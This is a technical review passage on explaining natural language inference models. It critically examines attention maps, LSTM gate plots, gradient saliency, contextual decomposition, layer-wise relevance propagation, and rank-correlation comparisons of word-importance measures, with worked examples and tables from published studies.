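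These results disagree with those of Liu and colleagues less than they appear to, because the studies tested different things. Liu and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked word pushes towards the label or away from it, and raw attention cannot mark a word as evidence against a label. The other two studies tested whether the top-ranked words carry information, which words that count against the label can also do. Raw attention can therefore be decent at finding relevant premise words but poor at showing whether they support or oppose the label. Attention × gradient seems to correct much of this weakness. Later work on text classification, such as *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), also ranks words by the gradient of the label with respect to their attention weights and checks how often removing the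 top word changes the decision.

All of these tests concern single words and mostly single rows of weights. The closest to a test on a grid is *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2021), which explains the predictions of the decomposable attention model on e-SNLI. Chen, Feng and colleagues also object that word-by-word scores don't show which words in the two sentences belong together. In their example, the premise describes a man playing an electric guitar on a stage, and the hypothesis describes a man playing banjo on the floor. A good explanation of the contradiction should select "guitar" and "banjo" as a pair.

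GMASK sorts the words of both sentences into groups and learns which group is enough to preserve the model's prediction. One test, on 2,000 sentence pairs, measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted label after removing the one to ten words that each method ranked highest. GMASK scored 0.361, barely above the 0.354 of the best of four other methods. Its lead was larger in ranking all the words from most to least important, where it scored 0.620 and the next best method scored 0.502.

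Testing attention saliency requires this kind of experiment, on a model that computes a full grid of alignments. But although the paper cites Ghaeini and colleagues, none of the five methods it compares uses attention or gradients of the alignment scores. None of the other studies measured |∂S/∂e_ij| on a grid either, so the evidence for attention saliency in NLI still comes largely from the original ten sentence pairs. Related gradient methods are still in use. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), researchers who study the internals of language models rediscovered input × gradient and renamed it attribution patching.

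## What can the values of LSTM gates tell us?

ESIM has one LSTM layer before its alignment step and another after it. Attention maps don't show what happens in either layer, but both compute gate values at every word, and these are as easy to plot as attention weights. Knowing what each gate multiplies helps us interpret the plots.

At word *t*, an LSTM combines the word's embedding x_t with its own previous hidden state h_(t−1):

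i_t = σ(W_i x_t + V_i h_(t−1) + b_i)

f_t = σ(W_f x_t + V_f h_(t−1) + b_f)

o_t = σ(W_o x_t + V_o h_(t−1) + b_o)

c̃_t = tanh(W_c x_t + V_c h_(t−1) + b_c)

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ c̃_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

Training sets the matrices W and V and the vectors b. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to between −1 and 1. The candidate c̃_t is the new content the network could store at this word. The input gate i_t multiplies this candidate, the forget gate f_t multiplies the old memory c_(t−1), and the output gate o_t multiplies the tanh of the new memory. ESIM's inference LSTM uses the same equations, with a compressed comparison vector in place of the embedding.

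A gate value of 0.9 means that the gate lets through 90% of some number. We cannot tell from the gate value how large that number is, whether it is positive or negative, or which label it favours.

### Gate plots for NLI models

In *Learning Natural Language Inference with LSTM*, Wang and Jiang (2015) plotted gate values the same year SNLI came out. Their match-LSTM reads the hypothesis one word at a time. At each word, it receives that word's hidden state and an attention-weighted average of the premise's hidden states. The classifier receives only the match-LSTM's last hidden state. The model labelled 86.1% of SNLI's test pairs correctly.

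The LSTM's input gates averaged 0.287 at stop words, such as articles and prepositions, and 0.347 at content words. The stop word "not", which can settle the label, averaged 0.444. Wang and Jiang took this as confirmation that the LSTM separates important word matches from unimportant ones. The pattern is sensible, but the gap of 0.06 between stop words and content words is smaller than the standard deviation within either group (0.084 and 0.116), so a single word's gate value is weak evidence even of which group the word belongs to.

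The forget gates averaged 0.446 for entailment pairs, 0.507 for neutral pairs and 0.536 for contradictions. Wang and Jiang hypothesised that the LSTM keeps mismatches in memory and discards good matches, and that the classifier predicts entailment by default if no mismatch remains. In their example of a contradiction, the premise describes a dog jumping for a Frisbee, and the hypothesis is "A cat washes his face and whiskers with his front paw." The forget gates were high from "his" onwards, from which Wang and Jiang inferred that the LSTM was retaining the mismatches at "cat" and "washes".

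That may be right, but the averages cannot show it. Eight words follow "washes", so if every entry of the forget gate had the average value for contradictions, 0.536, then by the end of the sentence the memory would keep 0.7% of what it held at "washes". A mismatch could survive only in entries whose forget gates stay much closer to 1, and we cannot tell from an average which entries those are or what they hold. The only conclusion Wang and Jiang drew from the output gates was that they tended to be high where the input gates were.

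Ghaeini and colleagues added saliency to this kind of plot. A gate's saliency is the vector of derivatives of the chosen label's score with respect to the gate's entries. For each word, they plotted the norm (overall size) of the gate vector and of its saliency vector. They did this for all three gates in both LSTM layers of ESIM-50, using the three garden pairs.

The saliency curves differed clearly between the pairs. For the neutral pair, saliency gathered at the end of the sentence, on "with her family", which the premise does not support. For the contradiction pair, the first LSTM had high saliency at "taking" and "in", while the inference LSTM's saliency was mainly on "nap". Saliency was also more concentrated in the inference LSTM than in the first LSTM for the neutral pair. Ghaeini and colleagues attributed this to the alignment step between the two layers, which lets the second layer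 work on the differences between the sentences.

Within each layer, the saliency curves of the three gates looked much alike, and Ghaeini and colleagues suggested interpreting them jointly. There is a simple reason for the likeness. Write d_t for the derivative of the label's score with respect to the memory c_t, and k_t for its derivative with respect to the hidden state h_t. Then

∂S/∂i_t = d_t ⊙ c̃_t, ∂S/∂f_t = d_t ⊙ c_(t−1), ∂S/∂o_t = k_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

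The input and forget gates share the factor d_t, and d_t contains k_t because the memory affects the score partly through the hidden state at the same word. The three curves will therefore tend to rise and fall together whatever the gates are doing, so their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

The backward LSTM sometimes stressed different words, and Ghaeini and colleagues concluded that the two directions provide complementary understanding of the sentence. They may be right, but it is hard to see what result would have counted against the method, since agreement between the directions would also have looked like confirmation.

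The position of "with her family" is another concern. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed that an LSTM's input saliency is concentrated in the last few steps of a sequence. The influence of an early input is multiplied by every later forget gate, and the product of those gates shrinks. They trained LSTMs on 100-step sequences of noise in which one block of steps indicated the class. With the block in the middle, the LSTM classified 98.6% of sequences correctly, so it must have used the block. Yet the overlap between the saliency map and the block was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. A redesigned network with a more direct path to early inputs scored 0.124.

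The bias toward late words is probably milder in ESIM, because its sentences are far shorter and its classifier receives a summary pooled over all positions. It also cannot explain "nap", the sixth of nine words. But a forward LSTM's saliency might well be high on "with her family" simply because the phrase comes last. Moving the phrase to the front ("With her family, a kid is having fun in the garden") would have been an easy check.

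### A wide-open gate can leave almost nothing

Suppose an LSTM with a one-entry memory reads a three-word sentence. At word 1 the input gate is 0.9 and the candidate is 0.8, so the network stores 0.72. The forget gates at words 2 and 3 are 0.5 and 0.1, which cut this to 0.36 and then 0.036. At word 3 the input gate is only 0.3, but the candidate is 0.9, so the network adds 0.27, which no later forget gate reduces.

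| | Input gate | Candidate | Stored at first | Later forget gates | Left after word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.036 |
| Word 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | none | 0.27 |

A plot of the input gate would make word 1 look three times as important as word 3, but word 3 leaves 7.5 times as much in memory. The forget gate's value is lowest at word 3, so its heat map would be palest at the word where the network erased most of its memory.

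Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, wrote out the general rule. Applying the memory equation repeatedly gives

c_t = Σ_j w_j ⊙ c̃_j, where w_j = i_j ⊙ f_(j+1) ⊙ … ⊙ f_t

The weight of word *j* is its input gate times every forget gate after it. In the example, the weights are 0.045 for word 1 and 0.3 for word 3. Levy and colleagues compared these weights to attention, but each memory entry has its own set of weights, they need not sum to one, and a word's weight can only fall as the sentence goes on.

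They also showed that this weighted sum accounts for much of the LSTM's performance. In one test, on predicting the next word of a text, a standard LSTM had a perplexity of 83.9 (lower is better). Making the candidate depend only on the current word improved it slightly, to 80.5, whereas removing the gates worsened it to 140.9. These results are a good reason to study gates. But each term in the formula is a product of many gates multiplied by a candidate, and no single gate value can represent it. In an unmodified LSTM, the candidate also depends on the previous hidden state, so even the full weight w_j applies to a position in the sentence and only loosely to the word there.

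Gate saliency does better on this example. The final memory changes by 0.04 for each unit of change in word 1's input gate and by 0.9 for each unit in word 3's, which ranks the words correctly. However, derivatives describe small changes to one gate at a time. When word 2 stores nothing, raising both forget gates to 1 increases the final memory by 0.684, but adding the predictions from the two derivatives gives an increase of only 0.36. They differ because each forget gate scales the effect of the other. A longer sentence has more forget gates in the product, so this error can be larger.

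Ghaeini and colleagues took the derivative with respect to the gate's value after the squashing function σ, so a nearly fixed gate can have high saliency even if no realistic change to the sentence would change its value.

### What one number per word hides

A gate in ESIM-50 has 50 entries in each direction, and one in ESIM-300 has 300. A norm reduces these entries to a single number, so gates that behave differently can have the same norm. For example, a gate with fifty entries at 0.4 has the same Euclidean norm as one with eight entries at 1 and 42 at 0, although the first lets through 40% of every value and the second passes eight values whole and blocks the rest.

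Trained LSTM gates vary in how often they are near 0 or 1. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015) found memory entries whose forget gates were almost always near 1, so they could hold a value for a very long time. In the network's first layer, though, most gates stayed away from the extremes. *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training* (2018) reports that an ordinary LSTM's gate values were spread fairly evenly. The average input gate could fall below 0.5 even at a meaningful word like "wrong", so a low value does not always mean that a word is unimportant.

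Studying single entries avoids the merging but requires choosing which ones to study, and most are hard to interpret. *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks* (2017) points out that an entry's activations often do not show which inputs matter for which outputs.

The best example of reading gates well is *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, in which Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied how an LSTM that predicts the next word tracks whether a subject is singular or plural. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb has to agree with "boys", not the nearer noun "car". They set each of the network's 1,300 units to zero in turn and measured how often the network still preferred the correct verb form. Two units had the largest effect. Without one of them, accuracy on sentences like this one fell from 92.0% to 48.0%, about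 chance level. Without the other, accuracy on sentences with a singular subject followed by a plural noun fell from 87.2% to 54.2%.

They interpreted the gates only after this. They first worked out that, to store the subject's number, a unit would have to open its input gate at the subject, keep its forget gate near 1 and its input gate shut until the verb, and open its output gate just before the verb. The measured curves followed this pattern closely, except that the input gate did not shut completely at the word after the subject. The researchers speculated that this might help with compound nouns.

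The gate curves are convincing because the deletions had already shown that the units mattered, and because Lakretz and colleagues had a specific pattern to compare the curves with. However, they deleted whole units and did not change the gates themselves. Deleting either of the two units also did little harm on short sentences, where the verb directly follows the subject, because other units also carried the number of the most recent noun.

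Like a hidden state, a gate value depends on more than the word beneath it in the plot, because it is computed partly from h_(t−1). In ESIM's inference LSTM, the input at "nap" is already a comparison between the two sentences. A high gate value at "nap" might therefore come from "nap", "taking a", the premise's "playing", or some combination.

Gate values might also reflect something with no linguistic meaning. *Visual Alignment Constraint for Continuous Sign Language Recognition* (2021) plotted averaged LSTM gate values over the course of training and found that gates with different functions behaved more alike than expected. It attributed this to the magnitude of the input features. All three gates receive the same input, so input vectors with larger magnitudes can shift all of them at once.

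### Following the content through the gates

Other methods use the gates without plotting them, by tracing the label's score back to the words and taking into account how much the gates let through. On the toy sentence above, such a method should attribute 0.036 of the final memory to word 1 and 0.27 to word 3.

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced contextual decomposition, which splits every hidden state into two parts:

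h_t = β_t + γ_t

Here β_t is the contribution of a chosen word or phrase by itself, and γ_t is every contribution that involves other words. Multiplying the β part of the last hidden state by the classifier's weights gives the phrase's score for each label.

A gate is hard to split between the phrase and the other words because both are inputs to the same function σ. Contextual decomposition splits the output by adding the inputs in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes. For example, if tanh has two inputs that both equal 1, the first one added contributes 0.76 and the second 0.20, so each is assigned the average, 0.48. After writing every gate and candidate as a sum of these averaged contributions, the method expands the products in the memory equation. It adds the terms that come only from the phrase to β, and those that mix the phrase with other words to γ.

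What counts as a phrase's own contribution is partly a matter of choice. Murdoch and colleagues left the output gate undivided because dividing it did not improve their results. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) generalises their method by listing 15 kinds of interaction in the forget and input gates and letting the user decide which ones to include in the phrase's contribution.

Murdoch and colleagues tested contextual decomposition on the sentiment of reviews. In "used to be my favorite", it scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while four other methods rated "favorite" as neutral or negative. They then collected film reviews in which a long phrase had the opposite sentiment to the whole review, and measured how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the separation was 0.74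 for contextual decomposition, 0.61 for a gradient method, 0.58 for leaving words out, and 0.33 for integrated gradients.

These tests compare the scores with what people, or a simpler classifier, thought of the phrases, so they measure plausibility more than faithfulness.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the label's score, distributes it over the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this until it reaches the words. The total stays nearly constant from layer to layer. Products need a special rule because there is no obvious way to divide credit between two numbers multiplied together. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) extended LRP to LSTMs by introducing a rule that gives all the credit to the content and none to the gate. The reasoning is that a gate controls the flow of information and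 is not information itself. Applied to the memory equation, this rule reproduces the product of gates that Levy and colleagues derived, so on the toy sentence it would give word 3 about 88% of the credit.

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras et al. (2019) compared these methods on a task with a known right answer. They trained LSTMs with a single memory entry to pick two marked numbers out of a sequence and either add them or subtract the second from the first. For subtraction, a faithful explanation should have a correlation of 1 with the first number and −1 with the second. They also took reviews that a larger LSTM had classified correctly, deleted up to three words per sentence, starting with those a method ranked highest, and measured the fall in accuracy. In the last column below, 0 is the effect of deleting random words and 100 is the effect of deleting words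 chosen by erasure, which ranks each word by how much the label's probability drops without it.

| Method | Subtraction: correlation with first number | Subtraction: correlation with second number | Effect of deleting top-ranked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, all credit to the content | 0.985 | −0.993 | 97 |
| Gradient × input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 66 |
| Erasure (drop in the raw score) | 0.990 | −0.690 | 96 |
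| Contextual decomposition | −0.259 | −0.500 | 92 |
| LRP, credit shared in proportion to value | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15 |
| LRP, credit shared equally | 0.077 | −0.289 | −3 |

On addition, the first four methods were all nearly perfect. Subtraction is harder because the LSTM has to track which number came first, and it uses its gates to do so. Arras and colleagues suspected that contextual decomposition failed because the gates were close to 0 or 1, where dividing up σ becomes inaccurate. They attributed erasure's problems to the missing number, since the LSTM had never been trained on a sequence with only one number to use.

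The task is tiny, so a method that passes it could still fail on a real model. But if a method fails with one memory entry, there is little reason to trust it with 300. The versions of LRP that assigned relevance to the gates did strikingly badly, both on this task and on the reviews.

Gates can still carry information. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, describe a game in which coins count only after the player has picked up a moneybag. They trained a simplified LSTM, with an input gate but no forget or output gates, to predict the final reward. The network learned to store the moneybag and use it to open the input gate for later coins. When LRP gave all the credit to the content and none to the gate, it found the coins but gave the moneybag no credit, although no coin would have counted without it. The versions of LRP that shared credit with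 the gate did find the moneybag.

An NLI model could treat "not" like the moneybag, as a word that changes how much of the following words the LSTM stores. LRP would then give "not" too little relevance. This need not happen. In the sentiment model of the earlier comparison, LRP gave negations high relevance in phrases like "not good", so some of their effect evidently passed through the content. LRP's arithmetic results also got worse when the LSTM had more memory cells, which suggests that larger networks may store some of the numbers in their gates.

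None of these tests used an NLI model, and ESIM would need further rules because its comparison step multiplies a word's state by the state of its counterpart, entry by entry. Neither state is a gate, so the principle of assigning all the credit to the content doesn't determine how to divide the credit between them.

### Changing the gates themselves

If ESIM chose contradiction because of strong gate activity at "nap", changing the gate at that word should change the contradiction score. To test this, one could set the inference LSTM's input gate at "nap" to its average over the other words, rerun the rest of the model and record the change in score. No experiment of this kind appears to have been published for an NLI model, so the most important test of the gate plots by Wang and Jiang and by Ghaeini and colleagues has yet to be done.

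The closest experiment changed hidden states rather than gates. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain their method with a network that adds three numbers. If some part of it holds the sum of the first two, then copying that part from a run on 4, 5 and 6 into a run on 1, 2 and 3 should change the output from 6 to 12. They made such swaps in NLI models trained on artificial sentences with quantifiers and negations, such as "every baker eats no bread". The results for a fine-tuned transformer partly matched the steps of a logical procedure for deriving the label, but those for a bidirectional LSTM did not match at all.

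However, that LSTM labelled only 46% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 88% for the transformer. It had not learned the task, so the swaps could reveal little, and the result is not evidence of what the gates do in a model that handles SNLI well.

A test on gates would also need controls, because any change to a network may disturb its output. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) includes such controls in a test that sets selected gate outputs to zero in the feedforward layers of audio-language models that judge whether a speaker is cognitively impaired. Because the models have only two possible answers, any set of gates that shifts the decision will seem to favour one of them. The study therefore compares each selected set with 20 random sets of the same size and, for the sets with the largest effects, with 20 others whose gates are about as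 active. In the garden example, the equivalent control would alter gates at words where they are as active as at "nap" but where nothing contradicts the premise.

### Gates in state-space models

Some models newer than the LSTM also use gates. Mamba, a state-space model, carries a running state along the sequence much as an LSTM does, then multiplies the output by a gate. The gate function is SiLU(g) = g × σ(g), which has no upper limit and can fall slightly below zero. Its value is therefore not a percentage, so the usual way of interpreting an LSTM gate plot does not apply.

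Most work on explaining these models traces outputs back to inputs. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2024) rewrites Mamba and several other gated networks as a form of attention that includes most of their components. For Mamba, the resulting explanations outperformed those from a narrower formulation, and for the other networks they were competitive with the best methods for transformers. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) combines attention-like matrices with gradients that pass through both the state-space part and the gate.

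LRP has also been applied to Mamba. *MambaLRP* (2024) identifies the layers where the total relevance does not stay constant and changes the rules there. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which concerns image models, treats Mamba's gate as a constant multiplier, so all the relevance goes to the content. This is in effect the rule from 2017, and it probably has the same moneybag problem. An input that acts only by opening a gate would get no relevance, and checking the total would not reveal the error because it would still add up correctly.

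## Do attention weights agree with other measures of word importance?

Ghaeini and colleagues judged their maps by eye on ten sentence pairs. Jain and Wallace used whole test sets to check whether attention ranks words in much the same order as other measures of importance do.

Their SNLI model has the single row of weights described earlier, so the results do not cover ESIM's grid of alignments. It scores each premise state h_t against the hypothesis vector Q:

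φ(h_t, Q) = v · tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 Q)

Training determines the values of v, W_1 and W_2. With a BiLSTM encoder, the model labelled 78% of the test pairs correctly, ten percentage points below ESIM.

### Gradients, leave-one-out and Kendall's tau

*Attention Alignments and Gate Activations as Explanations of Natural Language Inference Models* compared attention with two other measures of word importance. One of them, leave-one-out, deletes one premise word, reruns the model and records the distance between the old and new label probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute changes. If deleting "playing" changes the probabilities of contradiction, neutral and entailment from 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, the distance is 0.30.

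The gradient measure is the absolute derivative of the output with respect to the word's entry in the input, a list with a 1 for that word and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. By the chain rule, the derivative equals the word's embedding multiplied by the gradient at the embedding, so the measure is input × gradient without its sign. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed it, because they wanted to know how much a word matters given the attention shown in the heat map. Leave-one-out lets the model recompute the weights, so it also includes the word's effect on the output through attention.

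Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It takes every pair of words and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose attention ranks four words as "playing", "kid", "garden", "in", and leave-one-out ranks them as "playing", "garden", "kid", "in". Of the six pairs of words, only "kid" and "garden" are in opposite order, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. A τ of 0.40 means the two rankings order 70% of the pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance.

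### The results on SNLI

The table shows the mean correlations that Jain and Wallace found. The encoder without recurrence processes each premise word separately, so its state at "garden" contains nothing about "playing".

| Label | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, no recurrence | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Contradiction | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
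| Entailment | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Jain and Wallace found similar or lower correlations for the BiLSTM on their other datasets and concluded that attention agrees only weakly and inconsistently with standard measures of importance.

They also reported how often the correlation was statistically significant. For the BiLSTM on SNLI, it was significant for 46% to 61% of the pairs, depending on the label and the measure. But this share mostly reflects the length of the text. For two unrelated rankings of 14 words, the average length in their SNLI data, tau has a standard deviation of 0.20, so a single pair needs a tau of about 0.39 to be significant at the 5% level. In film reviews averaging 179 words, the mean correlation was 0.37, which was enough for nearly every review's correlation to be significant.

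They attribute the BiLSTM's lower correlations to the fact that attention weights apply to hidden states, which combine information from multiple words, whereas gradients and leave-one-out apply to the words themselves.

There is also an arithmetical reason. Write k for the derivative of the output with respect to the weighted sum of the premise states, and x_t for the input at word *t*. With the weights held fixed, the derivative for the BiLSTM is

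Σ_s α_s k · ∂h_s/∂x_t

because word *t* affects the states at every position *s*. Without recurrence it affects only its own state, and the sum shrinks to

α_t k · ∂h_t/∂x_t

The attention weight is now a factor in the measure it is compared with. This is also true of leave-one-out, because if c is the weighted sum, deleting word *t* from a model without recurrence changes c by α_t/(1 − α_t) × (c − h_t). A word with a tiny weight will therefore tend to rank last on all three measures, so some of the higher agreement comes from how the measures are defined.

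On every dataset Jain and Wallace tested except SNLI, leave-one-out agreed considerably better with gradients than with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, which made attention the measure that disagreed with the other two. They mention the exception only in parentheses, but it means their argument is weakest on the one NLI dataset they tested.

### Do the other methods agree with one another?

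In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with five newer methods: integrated gradients, LIME, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP. LIME masks random sets of words in many copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the results. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. SHAP divides the prediction among the words. One approximation builds on integrated gradients and the other on DeepLIFT.

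Their BiLSTM computes attention over each sentence without using the other, so the garden premise would get the same weights with all three hypotheses. Jain and Wallace's experiments used a different design. The table gives the range of mean tau values for the BiLSTM, excluding the two pairs in which one method builds on the other.

| Dataset | Attention with the five methods | The five methods with one another |
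|---|---|---|
| IMDb (sentiment of film reviews) | 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.56 to 0.74 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of sentences) | 0.11 to 0.14 | 0.44 to 0.87 |
| Quora (duplicate questions) | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.17 to 0.32 |
| MNLI (NLI on more varied text) | 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.23 to 0.50 |
| SNLI | 0.22 to 0.32 | 0.16 to 0.27 |

On film reviews, attention clearly disagrees with the other methods, which largely agree with one another. On SNLI, attention agrees with the other methods slightly better than they agree with one another. Jain and Wallace noticed the same exception with different methods and a different model. It doesn't extend to MNLI in this BiLSTM, so it may have more to do with SNLI's short captions than with NLI in general.

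The disagreement was worse in DistilBERT, a small transformer, where the five methods' correlations with one another on SNLI ranged from 0.06 to 0.15, again leaving out the related pairs. Even the two versions of SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, had a correlation of only 0.09. Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop judging attention by its rank correlation with other methods. Several earlier papers had presented a higher correlation as evidence that a modified attention mechanism was more faithful.

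### Noise among the unimportant words

Kendall's tau weights every pair of words equally, including pairs in which neither word matters. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) illustrates this with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". Two methods rate "great" far above the other words, at 1.00 and 0.80. The other six words score between 0.01 and 0.06, but in reverse order. The methods therefore agree on the order of six of the 21 pairs and disagree on 15, which gives a tau of −0.43, although anyone looking at the two heat maps would see the same explanation.

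Madsen and colleagues found that importance measures often work best for the top 20% of words and become noisy below that. In a 14-word SNLI premise, the top 20% is about three words. If two measures agreed perfectly on those three and ordered the other eleven at random, they would agree on the 36 of 91 word pairs that include a top word, while agreements and disagreements on the other 55 would cancel out on average. The expected tau would be 36/91, or 0.40, almost exactly the mean that Jain and Wallace measured. Mediocre agreement over the whole premise would give the same figure, so their result doesn't prove that attention picks the right top words.

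Jain and Wallace acknowledged the problem and gave two replies. First, noise should lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out just as much, yet those two measures agreed well. Second, noise should also lower the correlations for encoders without recurrence, yet those were high. Neither reply works for SNLI. It was the dataset where gradients and leave-one-out did not agree better with each other than with attention. And without recurrence, the attention weight is a factor in the other measures, which helps keep even the unimportant words in the same order.

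Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves and is 0.99 for the "great" example. But that value depends almost entirely on the word "great", and without it the correlation would be −1. They also took the consistently higher Pearson values on their four single-sentence datasets as a better estimate of agreement. Some of that difference is only a difference of scale. Between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients on short film-review sentences, for instance, Pearson's correlation was 0.54 and tau was 0.35. For normally distributed scores, a Pearson correlation of 0.54 corresponds to a tau of 0.36. On long reviews, Pearson's correlation was 0.60 and tau was 0.28, below the 0.41 expected from the same conversion, so noise among unimportant words may be lowering tau there. Neely and colleagues also tried Pearson's correlation and got results similar to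 those with tau.

Another remedy is to compare only the top few words, but this requires choosing how many. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, compared six methods on e-SNLI, using DistilBERT. Agreement generally rose as they compared more words, as it eventually must, because all methods agree once every word is included. They proposed counting only words that score above the sentence's average and above both neighbours. This increased the agreement of integrated gradients and input × gradient with the other methods, but did not improve on a fixed selection of more than five words.

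Some of the disagreement is about neighbouring words. The same researchers' next paper, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024), gives an example about shipyard workers unloading ships. No two methods chose the same top four words, but most highlighted some part of "are standing" and "are unloading". The paper found that the methods agreed more when compared by phrase than by single word. Three of the six methods, all based on gradients, systematically selected punctuation, which filled about a tenth of their top-four places. Since nearly every SNLI sentence ends in a full stop, punctuation is unlikely to be a cue to the label. The researchers suggested that these methods may find roughly where the evidence is without finding the exact word.

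### Can gradients and leave-one-out be trusted?

The comparison also assumes that gradients and leave-one-out are good measures of importance. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018), which Jain and Wallace cite, gives reasons to doubt this.

Feng and colleagues used a version of leave-one-out that measures how much the predicted label's probability falls when a word is removed. They estimated this fall with input × gradient, and reported that it chose the same words for removal as actually deleting each word in turn. They then removed the least important word from an SNLI hypothesis, leaving the premise unchanged, recomputed the importances, and repeated this for as long as the model predicted the same label. They also tried removing other words with low importance, to find the shortest hypothesis that kept the label. If the importances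 are a good guide, the remaining words should be the ones that justify the label.

The reduced hypotheses averaged 1.5 words, and the remaining words made little sense. For example, one premise was "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street", and the hypothesis was "Two man is dancing on the street". The model, a recurrent network called BiMPM, predicted contradiction with a probability of 0.98. When the hypothesis was reduced to "dancing", it still predicted contradiction, with a probability of 0.71, although the people in the premise are dancing.

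People could not do the same. For entailment pairs that the model had labelled correctly, their accuracy fell from 76% on the full hypotheses to 28% on the reduced ones. It fell from 76% to 61% for contradiction pairs and hardly changed for neutral pairs (55% and 53%). People had no clear preference between the reduced hypotheses and ones that had lost the same number of words at random.

One cause is that a word's importance depends on which other words are present. In one question from a reading-comprehension dataset, removing the word rated least important changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. A leave-one-out heat map shows each word's effect with all the others present, and it can change completely when one of them is removed.

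How far this discredits the measures is debatable. Feng and colleagues mainly blamed the models, which are overconfident on fragments unlike anything in their training data. If deleting a crucial word leaves the model's confidence unchanged, then a low leave-one-out score accurately describes a flawed model. Further training that rewarded uncertainty on reduced inputs lengthened the average reduced hypothesis on SNLI from 1.5 to 2.2 words without lowering accuracy. This supports their diagnosis, although the reduced hypotheses were still very short.

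Hypothesis-only cues probably contribute too. Feng and colleagues gave 50 reduced hypotheses for each label to the decomposable attention model of Parikh and colleagues, which chose the same label as BiMPM 81.3% of the time. The two models have little in common except that both were trained on SNLI, so they likely agree because both learned to associate certain words with certain labels. This would also affect Jain and Wallace's experiment, where only premise words receive scores. If the hypothesis alone determines the label, no premise word matters much, and every measure is ranking very small effects.

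Madsen and colleagues tested the measures on the same kind of SNLI model, using the mask-and-retrain method described earlier. Their summary score is 0% for a measure that does no better than masking random words, and would be 100% if masking the top-ranked words immediately lowered accuracy to the level reached with the whole premise masked.

| Measure | BiLSTM with attention | RoBERTa (a transformer) |
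|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.5% | not tested |
| Gradient | 18.7% | 50.7% |
| Input × gradient | −10.7% | 41.0% |
| Integrated gradients | −13.9% | 56.7% |

For the BiLSTM, input × gradient did worse than chance. Jain and Wallace judged attention against a closely related measure, but they dropped the sign and held the attention weights fixed, so the result may not carry over exactly. The negative scores may also be too low. Masking a word that strongly indicates one label can reveal that label, because the retrained model learns what the mask implies. Madsen and colleagues warn that this can make a measure look less faithful than it is.

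Other tests favour input × gradient. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022) reports that the method did particularly well on the paper's own test of faithfulness on e-SNLI, for every type of model it tried. Because these results differ so much, a low correlation between attention and input × gradient is weak evidence against attention.

### What a correlation can show

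Even with perfect measures, it would be unclear how high the correlation should be. Jain and Wallace called this a subjective question, and they did not regard gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth. They still thought that consistently poor agreement with several measures should give people pause.

Jukić and colleagues argue that a trained model can have only one ranking of word importance for a given decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one is unfaithful. Neely and colleagues doubt that a single correct ranking exists, and ask which of two words that contradict each other is more important.

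The doubt seems justified, because "importance" covers several different quantities. Suppose a premise describes a child as both "asleep" and "snoring", and the hypothesis is that the child is awake. Deleting either word alone leaves the contradiction in place, so leave-one-out may score both near zero, while attention may weight both heavily. Both measures could be accurate, but low leave-one-out scores wouldn't show that the model made no use of the words, and high attention weights wouldn't show that its prediction depended on each of them.

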